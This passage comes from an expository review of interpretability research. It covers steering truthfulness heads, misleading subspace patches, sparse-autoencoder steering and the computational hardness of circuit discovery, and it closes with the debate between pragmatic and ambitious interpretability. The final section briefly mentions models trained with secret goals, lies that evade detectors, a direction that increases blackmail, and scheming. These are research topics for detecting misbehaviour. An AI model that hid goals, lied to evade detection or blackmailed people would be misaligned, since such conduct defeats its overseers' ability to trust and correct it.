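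This is weaker evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness than it appears, because the researchers used the same activations to select the heads and to calculate the steering directions. If a head's activations barely separate the two kinds of answer, its direction will be mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have done badly because their edits were poor.

To find the best edit they could at each location, Wang and Veitch trained edits to make truthful answers more probable relative to untruthful ones, changing only the chosen heads. Trained edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as trained edits to all 1,024 heads. Trained edits to random sets of 16 heads often worked equally well. The researchers then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of these, editing that head alone was as effective as training edits to all 1,024, though none of the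 five had an accurate probe.

The selected heads did keep a slight advantage when the model rated given answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, though they don't consider the evidence firm.

The result is harder to interpret because an edit's strength at each moment could depend on the activations of every head in the same layer, even though the edit could write only to the chosen heads. An edit to a random head might therefore have used information from other heads in that layer. This weakens the case that truthfulness has no particular location in the model. But the original inference still doesn't follow, because the edit succeeded at a head that may not encode truthfulness.

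One counterexample shows that a successful edit can't establish a location by itself, though it doesn't show how often this inference is wrong. A researcher could support a claim about location by showing that equally well-trained edits elsewhere fail. To monitor truthfulness by watching a few attention heads, she needs to show that the model can't change its behaviour without them.

### From a patched direction to a representation

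Researchers can also patch one direction in activation space and leave the rest of a layer alone. If *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B changes B's activations *h* to

*h*(B) + (*v*·*h*(A) − *v*·*h*(B))*v*.

Patching a model's activations along a direction *v* can change the output as though some property of the input had changed, even if the model doesn't use *v* to represent that property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the patch can cause this change by creating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

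Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units, p, q and r. Units p and r copy x, and q is always 0. The output is 2q + r, so p has no effect on it. The table shows what happens when x is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run where x is 5.

| What she patches | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
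| p | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both p and q | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An equal mixture of p and q, as one direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit p resembles the barometer. Its value predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. Unit q is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies. Patching the mixture changes the output because p differs between the two runs, and the patch spreads that difference over both units, which moves q away from 0. Patching p and q separately leaves q at 0, so the output stays the same.

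Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of working out who receives something. The model has to keep track of which of two names comes first. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in a perceptron layer that had seemed unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that can't affect later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that can't affect the main name-copying heads.

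The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole perceptron layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
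| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the perceptron layer lost most of its effect without the unread part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction represents the order of the names and that the perceptron-layer direction is an illusion. When they replaced the perceptron layer's weights with random numbers, they even found a direction with a stronger effect.

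Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions can reject directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the direction for r is (0, 0, 1), which splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first piece cancels out at the output. Patching with only the second piece gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so r seems to fail the test.

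This result depends on the length of the remaining piece. If we stretch it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and r passes. The reply says that stretching would make the loss worse, but in this calculation it removes the loss. The mixture of p and q also passes if we stretch its remaining piece, and without stretching its output is 2.6, which is better than r's. The test can't distinguish r from the mixture in this network because only one direction affects the output. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since a different choice of axes would make the mixture look like the real pathway. They argue that it is meaningful in language models, where attention heads and perceptron layers have different functions.

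Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They think a patch that switches only 4% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure. The other measure can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the model has lost about half of its preference but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal. A part would then matter if patching it removed half of the preference, even if that didn't switch the answer by itself.

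The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the order of the names was easiest to control in the residual stream after the same layer, and that the perceptron layer carried hardly any information about it. Wu and colleagues mainly object to the word "illusion". They consider an unexpected pathway a fact about the network that a good method should find.

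A newly opened pathway may be as good as any other for someone who wants only control, but it is misleading as an explanation of what the network does when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all later layers read, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. For example, they traced which heads write to their residual-stream direction and found the ones they would expect from earlier work on the task.

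Dormant pathways might also explain why edits succeed in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact. ROME's change to a layer has roughly the same effect as an intervention along one direction. Makelov and colleagues constructed such interventions for GPT2-XL, which closely matched ROME in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of each direction that later computation can't use, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They don't regard this as a fault in ROME, since an edit is meant to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer already held the fact.

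### From what activates a feature to what it produces

Most features that respond to a concept don't also make a model produce it. A feature that is active on text about hair, for example, may not make the model write about hair.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the input and output roles of sparse autoencoder features separately in two Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," amplified the feature, and measured how much this raised the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list.

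One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score close to 0. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength it made the model repeat the word "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in its input. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

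Among 100 random features from each layer, high input scores were common in the first half of each model, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to produce words that often accompany the concept, such as "lenses" for a feature whose top token was "contact".

Arad and colleagues then applied their output score to the concepts in AxBench. The table gives the overall steering scores for the 9-billion-parameter model.

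| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores, but compared with the researchers' own run without selection, the score rose by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Each concept in the benchmark has one feature, so removing weak features also seems to remove their concepts from the average. If so, the comparison with LoRA and prompting favors the selected features, because the LoRA and prompting scores cover all the concepts.

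The output score is itself a small test of control, since it measures the effect of amplifying a feature. Its success shows that a brief intervention can predict how a longer one will go, but it doesn't show that a description of what activates a feature is enough for control.

Better information about inputs can still help, as Jørgensen and Hansen's labelled examples did. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that selecting only the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Its results suggest that one concept may be split among several similar features, so this method can miss useful ones.

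### From prediction to control

Researchers can control neurons without a detailed account of the mechanism behind their responses. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network to design images that would activate chosen neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, in macaque monkeys. The images drove many of these neurons to higher activity than natural images had, although the control was not perfect.

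*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes a public set of recordings from an experiment of this kind. Researchers showed three macaques 640 grey-scale images of objects on random backgrounds and recorded activity at sites in V4. For each site, they fitted a model to predict its response from the internal activity of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They then searched for new images that the model predicted would strongly activate the site. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* reports that the neurons' measured responses matched the predictions in such experiments.

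The researchers didn't have to know which cells connect to a site or how those cells compute its response. They did have to be able to show the animal any image the search produced, and they needed a model that stayed accurate on images unlike any it had been fitted to. The second requirement is demanding because a search for the strongest predicted response may favour images on which the model is wrong. Only a recording from the brain can rule this out. For example, *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images designed to activate models of the human amygdala, but an image that activates such a model may not activate a person's amygdala.

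Researchers can even control a neuron without a model that predicts its responses. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers showed macaques a batch of generated images and scored each image by the firing rate of one neuron. A search program used the scores to propose the next batch. This method can find an image that excites the neuron even if no one can predict how the neuron will respond to a very different image, so control doesn't bring general prediction either.

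These experiments change only the input. A model that predicts outputs from inputs can help someone choose an input, but choosing an internal intervention requires a model that predicts the effects of such interventions.

### Which inferences hold

No inference in the table holds without a condition.

| From | To | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Prediction | Holds under a condition | The explanation is complete and covers the new input |
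| Prediction | Explanation | Fails | A sign of the outcome can predict it without causing it |
| Location of a fact | Best layer to edit | Fails | An edit in one layer can override what others contribute |
| Explanation | Control | Holds under a condition | It covers the effects of the interventions available, and one of them can produce the desired behaviour |
| Successful edit | Location of a behaviour | Holds under a condition | Equally well-trained edits elsewhere fail |
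| Successful patch along a direction | What the network represents there | Holds under a condition | Other evidence shows that the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes |
| Description of what activates a feature | Control | Fails | Most features that respond to a concept don't produce it |
| Prediction | Control | Holds under a condition | The model predicts the effects of the available actions and stays accurate on the ones chosen |
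| Control | Prediction | Holds under a condition | The new case is close to those in which the intervention has worked |

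## How hard each query is to answer

How hard a query is to answer depends on whether it has structure that a method can exploit. A large network contains an astronomical number of circuits, but that alone doesn't make a good one hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues investigated the structure of each of their queries, and they cite the minimum spanning tree problem as a warning against judging difficulty by the number of candidates. Suppose someone wants to connect twenty towns as cheaply as possible, and a road could join any two of them. There are 20¹⁸, or about 2.6 × 10²³, ways to do this without a loop, but she can quickly find the cheapest by repeatedly adding the cheapest road that doesn't close a loop.

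### Measures of difficulty

Their results use five ideas from computer science:

- Problems with a polynomial-time method, whose running time is limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, count as tractable.
- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.
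- Σ₂ᵖ is the next level up. Here a "yes" means that some object passes a test in every one of a possibly vast number of cases, so even checking a proposed answer can be hard.
- A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the steep growth in running time depends only on some chosen quantity, such as the size of the circuit wanted. The problem is then manageable whenever that quantity is small.
- An approximation method returns an answer that is guaranteed to be close to the best one, such as a circuit at most 10% larger than the smallest.

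The hardness results below assume unproven conjectures that nearly all computer scientists accept, such as the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

### From cliques to circuits

One can prove that a query is NP-hard by showing how to turn a known NP-hard problem into it, which is called a reduction. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues start from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph has a clique of a given size k. A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines between them (edges). A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge, so a clique of three is a triangle.

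Take a graph with vertices A, B, C and D and edges AB, AC, BC, BD and CD. Only A and D have no edge between them. For k = 3, the reduction produces this network:

| Layer | Neurons | What each neuron computes | Value when the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | A copy of the input | 1 |
| Vertices | 4 | A copy of the input neuron | 1 |
| Edges | 5 | The sum of its two vertex neurons, minus 1 | 1 |
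| Output | 1 | The sum of the edge neurons, minus 2 | 3, so the output is 1 |

The network has 11 neurons. We now ask whether it has a sufficient circuit of at most 8 neurons on the input 1. (These sizes include the input and output neurons.)

The output is 1 only if its total is above 0, so a sufficient circuit needs at least three active edge neurons. An edge neuron is active only if the circuit also includes the neurons for both of its vertices. Three edges have at least three vertices between them, and exactly three only if the edges form a triangle. A sufficient circuit therefore needs at least eight neurons (the input, three vertex neurons, three edge neurons and the output), and one of that size exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. This graph contains two triangles, ABC and BCD. Of the 84 eight-neuron circuits that keep the input and output, only the two that match these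 triangles are sufficient.

If we delete the edge BC, the graph becomes a square with no triangle, and the network has 10 neurons. Any three of the remaining edges touch all four vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit now has 1 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 9 neurons. No sufficient circuit exists within a limit of 8.

The same construction works for any graph and any k. The graph has a clique of size k exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. Triangles are easy to find by checking every group of three vertices. But a graph with 100 vertices has about 1.7 × 10¹³ groups of ten, and no known method avoids this kind of growth for all graphs. Since the network takes little time to write down, a fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would also find cliques quickly.

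The reduction also shows that some restrictions don't make the query easier. Its network always has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1. The largest bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k, and the clique problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in k. The query therefore stays hard for shallow networks with small weights, even if the researcher wants only a small circuit. It becomes manageable if the whole network has few units, because she can then try every circuit, but this is little help with a large model.

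Finding a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size. Their proof doesn't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary. For ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, they rule out such a guarantee for any fixed factor. They also argue that polynomial-time methods that are right with high probability, or on all but a few problems, could exist only if widely held conjectures were false.

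### Why it is harder to cover every input

The local and global versions of the sufficient-circuit query differ by one phrase:

- Local: there is a circuit C such that C(x) = M(x), or ∃C: C(x) = M(x).
- Global: there is a circuit C such that, for every input x, C(x) = M(x), or ∃C ∀x: C(x) = M(x).

A researcher can check a proposed circuit for the local query by running the circuit and the network once each. For the global query, a single counterexample is enough to rule out a circuit, but confirming that the circuit is right may require testing every input. A network that takes thirty yes-or-no values has more than a billion possible inputs.

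Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems at that level. Their reduction uses statements that are always true, such as "it is raining, or it is not raining, or it is Tuesday". We can drop the last part and the statement is still always true, but we can't drop either of the others. The underlying problem is to decide whether some k parts of a long statement are enough to make it true in every case. (In the proof, each part combines three conditions.)

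The reduction turns each part into a pair of neurons, and the resulting network outputs 1 on every input. A circuit is globally sufficient only if the parts it keeps still cover every case. For a single input, such as one rainy Wednesday, keeping "it is raining" would be enough.

Because the local query is NP-complete, a researcher can efficiently translate it into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Programs that solve satisfiability often work well in practice, even though it is also NP-complete. The global query has no such efficient translation unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal.

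Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail on other inputs. Another, simpler explanation is that a local query doesn't require the circuit to be right on other inputs. The complexity result implies that no efficient check will generally reveal whether it is right on them.

### Results for each goal

The table lists the main results next to the goals that each query serves.

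| Query | Goal | On given inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnostic neurons | Description | Polynomial time | Open |
| Sufficient circuit within a size limit | Explanation, prediction | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit within a size limit | Explanation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Explanation | Open | Open |
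| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Explanation, prediction | Polynomial time | Open |
| Number of sufficient circuits within a size limit | Explanation | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Explanation | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Circuit robustness | Prediction | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Circuit robustness, few units to test | Prediction | Fixed-parameter tractable | Open, but fixed-parameter tractable if there are also few inputs |
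| Ablation and clamping | Control | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching | Control | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Quasi-minimal patching | Control | Polynomial time | Open |

"NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ" means that the query is at least as hard as anything in NP and no harder than the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has shown where in that range it lies. Adolfi and colleagues call global ablation and clamping NP-complete in their discussion, but their table and proofs support only this weaker result. coNP and Π₂ᵖ are NP and Σ₂ᵖ with "yes" and "no" answers swapped. #P is a class of counting problems, the hardest of which are at least as hard as anything in NP.

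The description query is easy because the researcher can run the network once on each listed input and then judge each unit separately. For the same reason, the query would stay tractable if it also required that ablating each unit affect behaviour.

Explanation, prediction and control become hard when the answer depends on combinations of units. In a network with 10,000 units, checking whether removing any single unit breaks an output takes only 10,000 tests, but there are about 50 million pairs to test and about 170 billion groups of three. This problem, called local ablation, is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of units removed, so no method can avoid this growth in every network.

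If every unit in the network is under test, the network is robust on a given input to the removal of any k units exactly when no set of k or fewer units breaks the output. Confirming a prediction that the network will withstand such damage is therefore as hard as ruling out the existence of a set that breaks it. If the researcher is interested in only twenty units, she can test every combination of them in about a million runs.

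Necessary circuits are hard to find even for one input because they are defined in terms of every sufficient circuit, and there may be a vast number of those to check.

Counting matters for explanation because it would show how many rivals a circuit has. Méloux and colleagues could count rivals by exhaustive search only because their networks were tiny. The #P result suggests that no general shortcut exists for large networks. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that a count would show how likely a rough search is to find a good circuit.

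Each goal has at least one tractable query, so no goal is easy or hard as a whole. A query's difficulty depends more on whether units interact, how many inputs the answer covers, and how strictly the query limits size.

### A fast search for quasi-minimal circuits

A quasi-minimal circuit can be found quickly because only one of its units has to be a known breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues' method resembles guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range:

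1. Choose an order in which to remove the units.
2. Label the full network "yes", because it gives the right output, and the emptied network "no".
3. Test the circuit halfway between the two. If its output is right, it becomes the new "yes", and otherwise it becomes the new "no".
4. Repeat until "yes" and "no" differ by one unit. Return the "yes" circuit, with that unit as the breaking point.

On the small network with a = b = 1, suppose we remove the hidden units in the order h4, h2, h1, h3:

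| Units removed | Circuit left | Total | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {h1, h2, h3, h4} | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| All four | Empty | −2 | 0 | No |
| h4, h2 | {h1, h3} | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| h4, h2, h1 | {h3} | 0 | 0 | No |

The last two rows differ only by h1, so the search returns {h1, h3} with h1 as the breaking point. That circuit happens to be one of the two smallest sufficient circuits.

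The order h1, h2, h3, h4 gives a much worse result. The halfway circuit is {h3, h4}, with a total of −1, so it becomes the new "no". The next test is {h2, h3, h4}, whose total is 0, so it fails too. The search therefore returns the whole network, with h1 as the breaking point, which answers the query correctly but doesn't simplify the network at all.

The result also depends on how we search. With the order h1, h4, h2, h3, the halfway circuit {h2, h3} works and {h3} fails, so the search returns {h2, h3}. If we instead removed units one at a time in the same order and stopped at the first failure, we would again be left with the whole network, because removing h1 leaves {h2, h3, h4}, which fails.

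Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights or gradients to choose a removal order that favours smaller circuits. In the small network, removing units with the lowest output weights first works well. Whatever the order, a network with a million units needs only about twenty tests.

The proof assumes that emptying the network changes its output. This is false for the small network's other three inputs, where all sixteen circuits are sufficient, so there is no breaking point.

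Quasi-minimal patching uses the same search in reverse, from no patched units to all of them. Suppose we want the inputs (a = 1, b = 0) and (a = 0, b = 1) to both give the output for (a = 1, b = 1), and we patch in the order h1, h2, h3, h4. Patching {h1, h2} fails on (a = 1, b = 0), but patching {h1, h2, h3} works on both inputs. The search returns {h1, h2, h3}, with h3 as the breaking point.

### What existing search methods find

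Automated circuit searches predate these results. One of the best known is ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It goes through a model's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on its behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is unlikely to solve the hard queries because it runs in polynomial time, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

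A similar search on the small network can keep a unit that isn't necessary. Suppose a = b = 1, and the search tries to remove h1, h2, h3 and h4 in that order, keeping any unit whose removal changes the output. Removing any one of h1, h2 and h3 from the full network changes the output, so all three stay. Removing h4 changes nothing, so it goes. The result is {h1, h2, h3}, in which only h3 is a breaking point. Without h4, h1 and h2 are no longer both necessary, but the search has already passed them.

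A second pass would remove h1 and leave {h2, h3}. Hadad and colleagues compare the number of tests that such searches need and what each one guarantees:

| Search | Tests for 1,000 components | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | About 10 | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass | 1,000 | Meets a quasi-minimal circuit along the way |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | Up to about 500,000 | Returns a locally minimal circuit |

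Even repeated passes take a polynomial number of tests. This weakens the argument about ACDC, because a polynomial-time search can achieve more than quasi-minimality. The hardness proof for minimal circuits applies to those within a size limit. The table lists as open whether a fast method can always find some minimal circuit, whatever its size. It can if adding units never makes a sufficient circuit fail, because every locally minimal circuit is then minimal.

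ACDC also differs from the formal query by accepting small changes in a model's output and replacing removed activations with values from other inputs instead of zeros. The comparison is therefore a plausible but unproven account of what ACDC does.

If Adolfi and colleagues are right, a researcher who uses such a search can't assume that every unit in the circuit matters, so her explanation may give spare units a role they don't have. She also can't assume that the circuit is short, or that it predicts the network's output on inputs she didn't test. She still has a unit whose removal breaks the circuit, but she has to check whether removing it also breaks the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues think these limits explain why published circuits are often unfaithful or larger than necessary, and why results vary so much between tasks and settings. The effect of removal order in the small network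 fits that explanation.

### Objections to the hardness results

A hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every network, but researchers care about trained networks. The networks in the proofs encode cliques and logical statements, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet people regularly solve large practical instances.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis is a sensible starting point when so little is known about the structure of trained networks. They allow that real networks may have helpful structure, such as redundancy, but say that the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence is fairly weak. It consists mostly of existing searches returning unfaithful or oversized circuits, and poor metrics or badly chosen stand-in values could produce the same failures. A better test, which they also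 suggest, would be to look in trained weights for properties that make queries easy.

The proofs are also about multi-layer perceptrons, whereas most current interpretability research is about transformers. Adolfi and colleagues point out that transformers contain perceptrons, so searching for circuits of individual neurons in a transformer involves the same kind of problem. This is a good reason not to expect transformers to be easier in general. The fast searches should apply to transformers more directly than the proofs do, because they need only a way to remove or patch a component and run the model.

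Many researchers look for circuits made of attention heads or whole layers instead of neurons. This makes the search easier, because a model divided into twenty components has only about a million possible circuits, few enough to test them all. But Adolfi and colleagues recommend neurons for perceptrons because neurons better reflect what the network computes. A layer that does several jobs at once may be easy to include in a circuit but hard to explain, which may be acceptable to someone who only wants to change a behaviour.

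Finally, the queries require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, while researchers usually accept a close match. The results on approximation don't show whether accepting a close match would make the queries easier, because they relax the requirement on the circuit's size rather than on its accuracy. Adolfi and colleagues accept that approximate outputs deserve study, and note that allowing continuous values makes some problems much easier but not others. For example, finding the best solution to a set of linear constraints is tractable if the variables can be fractions but NP-hard if each must be 0 or 1. However, finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points is NP-hard whether the lines can run in any direction or only horizontally and vertically.

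The hard cases remain hard even if the circuit's output may differ slightly from the network's. If a network can output only 0 or 1, a circuit that comes within 0.5 of its output must match it exactly, so the clique reduction still works. It might be easier to find a circuit that is right on most of a large set of inputs, and the proofs don't rule that out.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues (whose definitions of minimality came up earlier) show how much a search can guarantee on small networks. To certify that a circuit stays close to the network throughout a region of inputs, they use what they call a siamese encoding:

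1. Make a copy of the network in which only the circuit runs and every removed component has a fixed value.
2. Connect the copy and the original to the same input, so that they form one larger network with both sets of outputs.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, whether any input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than the tolerance δ.

Their verifier, α-β-CROWN, certifies the circuit if it can prove that no such input exists.

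We can do this by hand for the small network, comparing totals as a and b range from 0 to 1. The total of {h1, h3} always equals the network's, so this circuit passes at any tolerance. The total of {h1, h2, h3} exceeds the network's by exactly a, because h4 is missing. In a region where a can reach 1, a verifier would have to reject that circuit for any tolerance below 1.

Hadad and colleagues cover a range of stand-in values by giving the two copies separate inputs. The copy with components removed runs on a listed input, while the original runs on any input in the region. The original's activations replace those of the removed components. The verifier then has to show that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every input in the region that the original could receive.

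These certificates replace ordinary tests in the searches described above. With repeated passes, the search produces a certified circuit that would lose its certificate if any single component were removed. Hadad and colleagues also prove a link between circuits and small "blocking" sets of components, which lets them find circuits with stronger guarantees of minimality. The small network suggests how this link can help. On a = b = 1, the smallest sets that share a unit with each of the necessary circuits {h3} and {h1, h2} are {h1, h3} and {h2, h3}, which are also the smallest sufficient circuits.

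These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, since the guarantees cover regions around listed inputs instead of every possible input and still take computing time to obtain. Each certificate can take a long time to compute, so Hadad and colleagues offer a choice between searches that need fewer certificates and searches that guarantee a stronger form of minimality. Verifiers often save time by calculating bounds on a network's outputs instead of exact ranges. If the bounds are too loose, a verifier may fail to certify a good circuit, and the search will keep a component that it could have removed.

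### Proving that something is unnecessary

A related problem is to prove that a system doesn't need one of its inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when a sensor or data field can be removed without changing any of a system's decisions. In its example, a controller has two hazard sensors and six diagnostic sensors. All six diagnostic sensors can be removed because they never affect the controller's choice of action. But without the second hazard sensor, the controller can't distinguish a case in which it should brake from one in which it should steer.

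Checking whether a single input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete if the system is a compact circuit and every combination of input values is possible. The difficulty comes entirely from having to cover every combination, since the check doesn't involve choosing among sets of variables. By contrast, testing the removal of one hidden unit on one example takes a single run.

If every combination of inputs is possible, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves all the decisions, and it contains every input that makes a difference in at least one case. If some combinations never occur, there may be several minimal sets, and deciding whether one of a given size exists becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For example, if the small network only ever receives a = b = 0 or a = b = 1, either input alone is enough to determine the output. If all four combinations can occur, both are necessary.

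Simas also examined a classifier of handwritten digits that reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but preserving every prediction across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations required fifteen. For each of the four extra blocks, he found a pair of inputs that differ only in blocks outside the original eleven but receive different predictions.

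The classifier is a decision tree, so he didn't have to run it billions of times. Each of its final branches covers a simple range of values for each block and gives one prediction. If two branches with different predictions overlap on all the blocks that remain, removing the other blocks would change some decision. Comparing branches therefore covers every input. A neural network doesn't generally come with such a list of branches, but the example shows how known structure can make a query about every input practical.

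Simas's results concern inputs and don't carry over directly to hidden units. He requires only that some rule could recover the right decision from what remains, whereas a sufficient circuit has to produce the output using the network's own weights. The small network's hidden layer has only four possible states, and h3 and h4 are enough to determine the output in each of them. But {h3, h4} is not a sufficient circuit on a = b = 1, because h4 lowers the total and the network outputs 0.

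## Which goal interpretability research should pursue

Researchers can't have strict answers to every question, so they have to decide which answers they need most. They disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what it means to understand a network.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to predict a network's behaviour or to meet other practical goals with it. By this definition, someone who knows the formula a + 2b − 2 understands the small network well enough if she only wants to predict its outputs, but not if she has to repair it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take explanation itself as the aim. By their standard, the formula doesn't explain the network's mechanism, whatever her purpose, because it leaves out the internal steps.

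One objection to the practical definition is that anyone who can read a barometer would count as understanding the weather. The reply is that such a person would fail most other practical tests, such as predicting the weather after someone has tampered with the barometer. The usual objection to aiming for explanation is that an explanation nobody has to use may be just a persuasive story. To prevent this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be falsifiable.

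Both sides therefore want explanations to pass tests. They disagree about whether that is enough when two incompatible explanations pass the same ones.

### Progress on practical tasks

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study of misleading patches, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains why it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks.

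The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was much of the reason. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The error fell but never reached zero, and it wasn't clear what a smaller error was good for. The researchers learned more by testing the practical prediction that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly wrong.

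The team now recommends starting with a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, then choosing a proxy task that measures progress on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to find hidden goals in future systems, one group can train a model to have a secret goal and another can try to discover it. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, even if they ignore the model's internals.

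A proxy task can also test understanding. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model behaves as it does can predict the effect of an intervention and then try it. Google DeepMind's team prefers predictions about behaviour to claims that use interpretability's own concepts. For example, it would be more convinced by a direction that makes a model blackmail people more often than by a feature that seems to represent the right concept.

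Researchers may get good at the proxy task without solving the real problem. A lie detector that reacts only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss any carefully planned lie. The team acknowledges this risk and advises researchers to test on different data and to replace a proxy task that no longer tracks the North Star.

The blog post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that practical scores will crowd out understanding, because researchers can't pursue both for long. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, whose text nobody can trace to particular parts of an activation and which may invent the thoughts it reports. The warning about incentives is plausible, but the example is weak. Text from such a system led to some understanding when it helped Anthropic trace a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to the model's training data.

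Another critic, commenting on the team's post, wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that a demand for practical results within ten years might have stopped them. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so anyway because they enjoy it. It suggests stopping such work after about two weeks to look for a task that would confirm any insight.

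### Complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. The programmer learns a little from each message and may piece together a misleading picture. With a debugger, she can see the program's internal state and may immediately find that several of her assumptions were wrong. Seeing the internal state matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as the hypotheses that a model is scheming and that it is not.

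He also argues that if researchers know why a safety method works on today's models, they have a better chance of knowing whether it will work on very different future ones. People sometimes fix software by changing settings until it works, but because they don't know why the fix worked, they have no idea when it will fail.

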